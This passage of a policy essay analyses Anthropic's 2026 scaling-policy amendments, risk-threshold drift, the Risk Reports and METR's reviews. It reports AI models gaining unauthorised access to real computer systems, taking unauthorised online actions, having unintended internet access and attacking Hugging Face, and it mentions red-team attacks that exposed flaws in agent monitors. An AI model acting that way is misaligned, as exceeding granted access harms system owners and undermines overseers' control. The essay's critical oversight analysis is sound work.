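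On that view, a company can raise the alarm without stopping development, provided it sets a definite line and admits when it has crossed it. This brings Painter closer to version 3.0 than the frog metaphor suggests, and it fits his praise for the new reporting. But it also means that reports need to disclose when the company has passed a limit it set in advance, because a statement that risk has risen somewhat is no substitute.

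### The pressure not to declare a crossing

Someone at the company has to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, and the old policy made that hard. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, which he thought could badly damage the company for little public benefit. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls because of this pressure. He expects it to be easier to write honestly in a Risk Report, where no particular finding has such severe consequences.

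This is a serious problem for the claim that fixed thresholds sound an alarm, because the people who would have to sound it are the ones it would hurt. GovAI's point is that outsiders can learn something from a pause because it hurts the company. That harm also gives the company a reason to avoid concluding that it must pause. Version 3.0 weakens the incentive to deny that a threshold has been crossed, which also makes admitting it less striking.

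Some of the pressure will remain, because a report that describes high risk could still bring in regulators or frighten customers. Version 3.0 also lacks the old policy's guard against motivated judgement, a rule that treated a model as over the threshold if it was unclear whether it had crossed it.

### What version 3.0 does to prevent drift

Version 3.0 partly protects against the pattern in the invented example. Anthropic must assess risk in absolute terms, acknowledge when it considers that risk significant, and discuss whether it has crossed the policy's thresholds, so readers can judge the risk by more than how it has changed since the last report.

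But the policy puts no number on "significant", and Anthropic can revise its thresholds. It reworded the automated research threshold in version 3.1, calling this a clarification, and the novel weapons threshold in version 3.3. Neither change is necessarily a loosening. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed one. He would rather they honoured the threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Outsiders also may not agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold, though they agreed that the risk was low.

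Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes to its safeguards and assess how they affect the overall risk. It promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from raising that risk significantly. These commitments make it harder to weaken a protection quietly, but they won't catch danger that grows because the models improve while the protections stay the same. And because the risk is compared with the level in the previous report, several small relaxations could each pass as insignificant.

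Comparing each report with the first would catch more. If the company always used the same method and overstated the risk by the same factor, the comparison would still show the 17-fold rise in the example. Version 3.0 doesn't require this comparison, and keeping the same method would be difficult because companies have to replace tests once models pass them.

The rule that comes closest to forcing a decision requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a report that relies heavily on rivals' risk, so people further from the daily work must agree to the report. But the rule applies only if Anthropic first determines that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry. If each report finds that the risk has risen slightly but is still low, the board and the Trust never have to approve one.

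Williams and Freund suggest adding a requirement that Anthropic's board approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. This would restore a fixed point at which someone had to decide, without requiring a halt that could ruin the company. Because a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary board meeting, Anthropic could reasonably treat a model as above the threshold when in doubt, as it had to under version 2.2.

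## What has happened under the new policy since February 2026?

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months, and three of those amendments reworded a capability threshold. This bears directly on Painter's worry, because a company can move a limit in small steps as well as let a model gradually approach a fixed one.

### The automated research threshold

Most of the policy's remaining binding commitments depend on this threshold, including the two promises to delay and the only firm requirement to get an outside review. In version 3.0, Anthropic provisionally defined it as two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, within a single year.

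Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, replaced that definition with two tests, either of which is enough. The first is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is met if Anthropic sees or expects a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, with AI capabilities as a whole improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still more acceleration.

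Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, the combined annual gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would raise it to about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic said readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

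Three months later Anthropic changed the definition again in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anthropic writes in the changelog that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

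Anthropic made the July change in response to the question of whether steady or slowing AI progress would cross the threshold if it was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not. Suppose AI progress used to run at ninefold a year and still does, but would have slowed to threefold without AI's help. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years at threefold make ninefold. That meets the doubling requirement in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than it used to be. To meet the requirement in version 3.4, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year.

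Anthropic's reason is that if other factors keep slowing progress while AI speeds it up, the pace may hold steady instead of accelerating out of control. That is a sensible explanation of the threshold's purpose, but in this example Anthropic would depend on AI for half its rate of progress without having crossed its only threshold for automated research.

### The threshold for novel weapons

In version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now meets it if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do everything from designing a chemical or biological agent to deploying it without one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit.

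Anthropic lowered the damage required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse, but raised the ability required, from significant help to replacing a specialist. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing anyone could have met the old ability requirement but would not meet the new one. Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

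According to a footnote, Anthropic measures the need for a specialist against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date counters drift, because without it each new model would look less important as weapons developers came to rely on earlier ones.

Version 3.3 also changed when Anthropic must analyse a single model between Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, it had to analyse a newly released model if that model was significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report. Now the model must be significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in the system cards that accompany releases. In this case, the baseline for comparison can therefore rise between Risk Reports. Suppose model B is slightly more capable than model A, and model C slightly more capable than B. If Anthropic has covered A in a Risk Report and B in a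 system card, it doesn't have to analyse C, even if C is significantly more capable than A.

### Clarification or drift?

Anthropic described the April amendments as minor and said they didn't significantly change the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the research threshold match its original intent.

There are good reasons to take that at face value. The first test in version 3.1, whether AI could replace the whole research staff, gave Anthropic another way to find that it had crossed the line, and Anthropic would have had little reason to add it if the aim were to avoid crossing that line. Version 3.4 restored a comparison with past progress that version 3.1 had dropped from version 3.0. Anthropic also published every change and gave a reason for it. Some amendments tightened the policy. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been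 able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

The case for drift starts with changes to the threshold. Version 2.2 put a number on it. Version 3.0 kept the comparison period, 2018–2024, but dropped the number, and version 3.1 replaced the period with Anthropic's own estimate of how fast AI would advance without help from AI. The July amendment restored a historical comparison as an extra condition. It was harder in July than a year earlier to tell in advance what would count as crossing the threshold.

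The timing of the July wording also invites suspicion, because it took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, the first in which Anthropic would apply it. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about that report, Anthropic showed its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly, but not at the doubled rate its definition requires. This doesn't mean that any model would have crossed the threshold as Anthropic defined it in April. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by judging new models against both the previous and current wording, at least for the first report after a change.

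I find it hard to call the novel weapons change drift, because it moved in both directions. The research threshold looks worse to me, less because of any one edit than because it is still the only one. Anthropic has noted in every version since 3.0 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, but after four amendments it hadn't added any.

### The February and August Risk Reports

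Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, came out in February and focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. The second report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. The February ratings below are quoted from Anthropic, while the August ratings come from commentators' accounts of the report.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
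| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher than in February, but not above low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | No rise reported |

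The increase in the misalignment risk rating got the most attention. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. A news article carried by Webull adds that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support a "very low" rating, but chose the more cautious one because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of those arguments, agrees with the higher rating.

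The rise in the risk rating for automated research attracted less notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website rud.is, describes the rating as staying at "low", although it was "very low" in February. Anthropic may have raised it in an update between the two reports. Either way, a careful reader of the August report mistook a higher rating for an unchanged one, which is a small example of what Painter feared. The commentary also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this threat had saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to tell them apart.

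The sabotage rating went up between the two reports, but they are harder to compare than the table suggests because the definition of the threat became narrower. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes by AI in high-stakes situations as part of the threat. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it explicitly excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes.

Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, as several release cycles' worth of progress. The August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and doesn't plan to release. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

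### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also disclosed a gap in the use of the bioweapon classifiers that Anthropic introduced with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The Next Web considers this the most serious part of the report, though most coverage led with the misalignment rating.

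Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it rated the risk from non-novel weapons as very low in February. The accuracy of a Risk Report depends on how well the company understands its own safeguards, and in this case Anthropic was mistaken about them.

The episode doesn't reflect well on the old policy either, because the gap's first nine months fell under version 2.2. Anthropic had switched on the required protections but missed a place where one of them wasn't working. The old rules allowed lighter arrangements for sufficiently trusted users, so the gap may not have broken them, but Anthropic hadn't chosen it deliberately. A threshold can prompt a company to install a safeguard, but finding out whether the safeguard is running takes monitoring and a duty to report failures, like the one in version 3.

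Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but now says he was wrong. He credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic did not have to seek an outside review of the February report, because it judged Opus 4.6 to be far from automating research. METR reviewed the automated research section anyway, with access to some non-public material. That section took up about five of the report's roughly 100 pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage.

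In its review of 8 May, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its rating of "very low". Much of the dispute concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing response as negative.

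METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. The July change to the threshold doesn't resolve that objection. It clarifies that even a dramatic contribution from AI won't count under the acceleration test if the overall pace stays the same.

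METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. If it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic planned changes to the section in response, and METR revised its review to cover them. The second version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

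METR later reviewed two sections of the August report, publishing its assessment of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the automated research section on 5 November. Both came more than two months after the report. With a new report due every three to six months, a delay that long limits how far outside review can serve as an early warning.

In March, a METR staff member also spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents by attacking them, and found several new vulnerabilities.

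### Alarms that didn't come from a Risk Report

The clearest warnings of the year came from incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes three cases, first disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was testing the models without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a case from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

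Anthropic paused some training and evaluations in response. No threshold required this, and version 3 has none for cyber abilities, which Mowshowitz finds odd. The pauses show that Anthropic will sometimes stop work when no rule requires it, as it had said in version 3.1 it might. But they were partial and temporary, so they can't show whether Anthropic would halt a leading model for months while a competitor continued, as the old promise required.

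Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the evaluation concerned, and that Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review. An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted the review. An incident can alert a whole industry in a way that a change from "very low" to "low" can't, but only if somebody finds it, and by then the models have already done something they shouldn't have.

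The nearest comparison is OpenAI, which kept capability thresholds. In September it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. TIME's account of Painter's metaphor described this kind of moment as missing, when a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold the company had set in advance. Outsiders can notice such an announcement without comparing two long reports.

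However, the declaration doesn't show that a threshold will make a company stop, because OpenAI still released Astra, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. A company loses fairly little by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold if it can hold back one dangerous use and sell the rest. That would be much harder with automated research, where the dangerous ability is also the one that helps the company build its next model. Cyber abilities are probably also easier to demonstrate, because a model that breaks into a test system leaves evidence that sceptics can examine, whereas Anthropic could not prove or rule out the risk from the biology tests of 2025.

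### Painter's testimony to the Senate

According to METR, Painter's written testimony of 30 September covers the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and how to better anticipate future incidents. METR does not mention capability thresholds or Anthropic's policy in its description.

Anticipating incidents is nevertheless close to the early warning that METR wanted from thresholds in 2023, and Painter had suggested tying thresholds to incident reports. Incidents had occurred by the summer of 2026, and Anthropic drew on them when it raised its misalignment rating. But it hasn't specified in the policy what kind of incident, or how many, would oblige it to do more.
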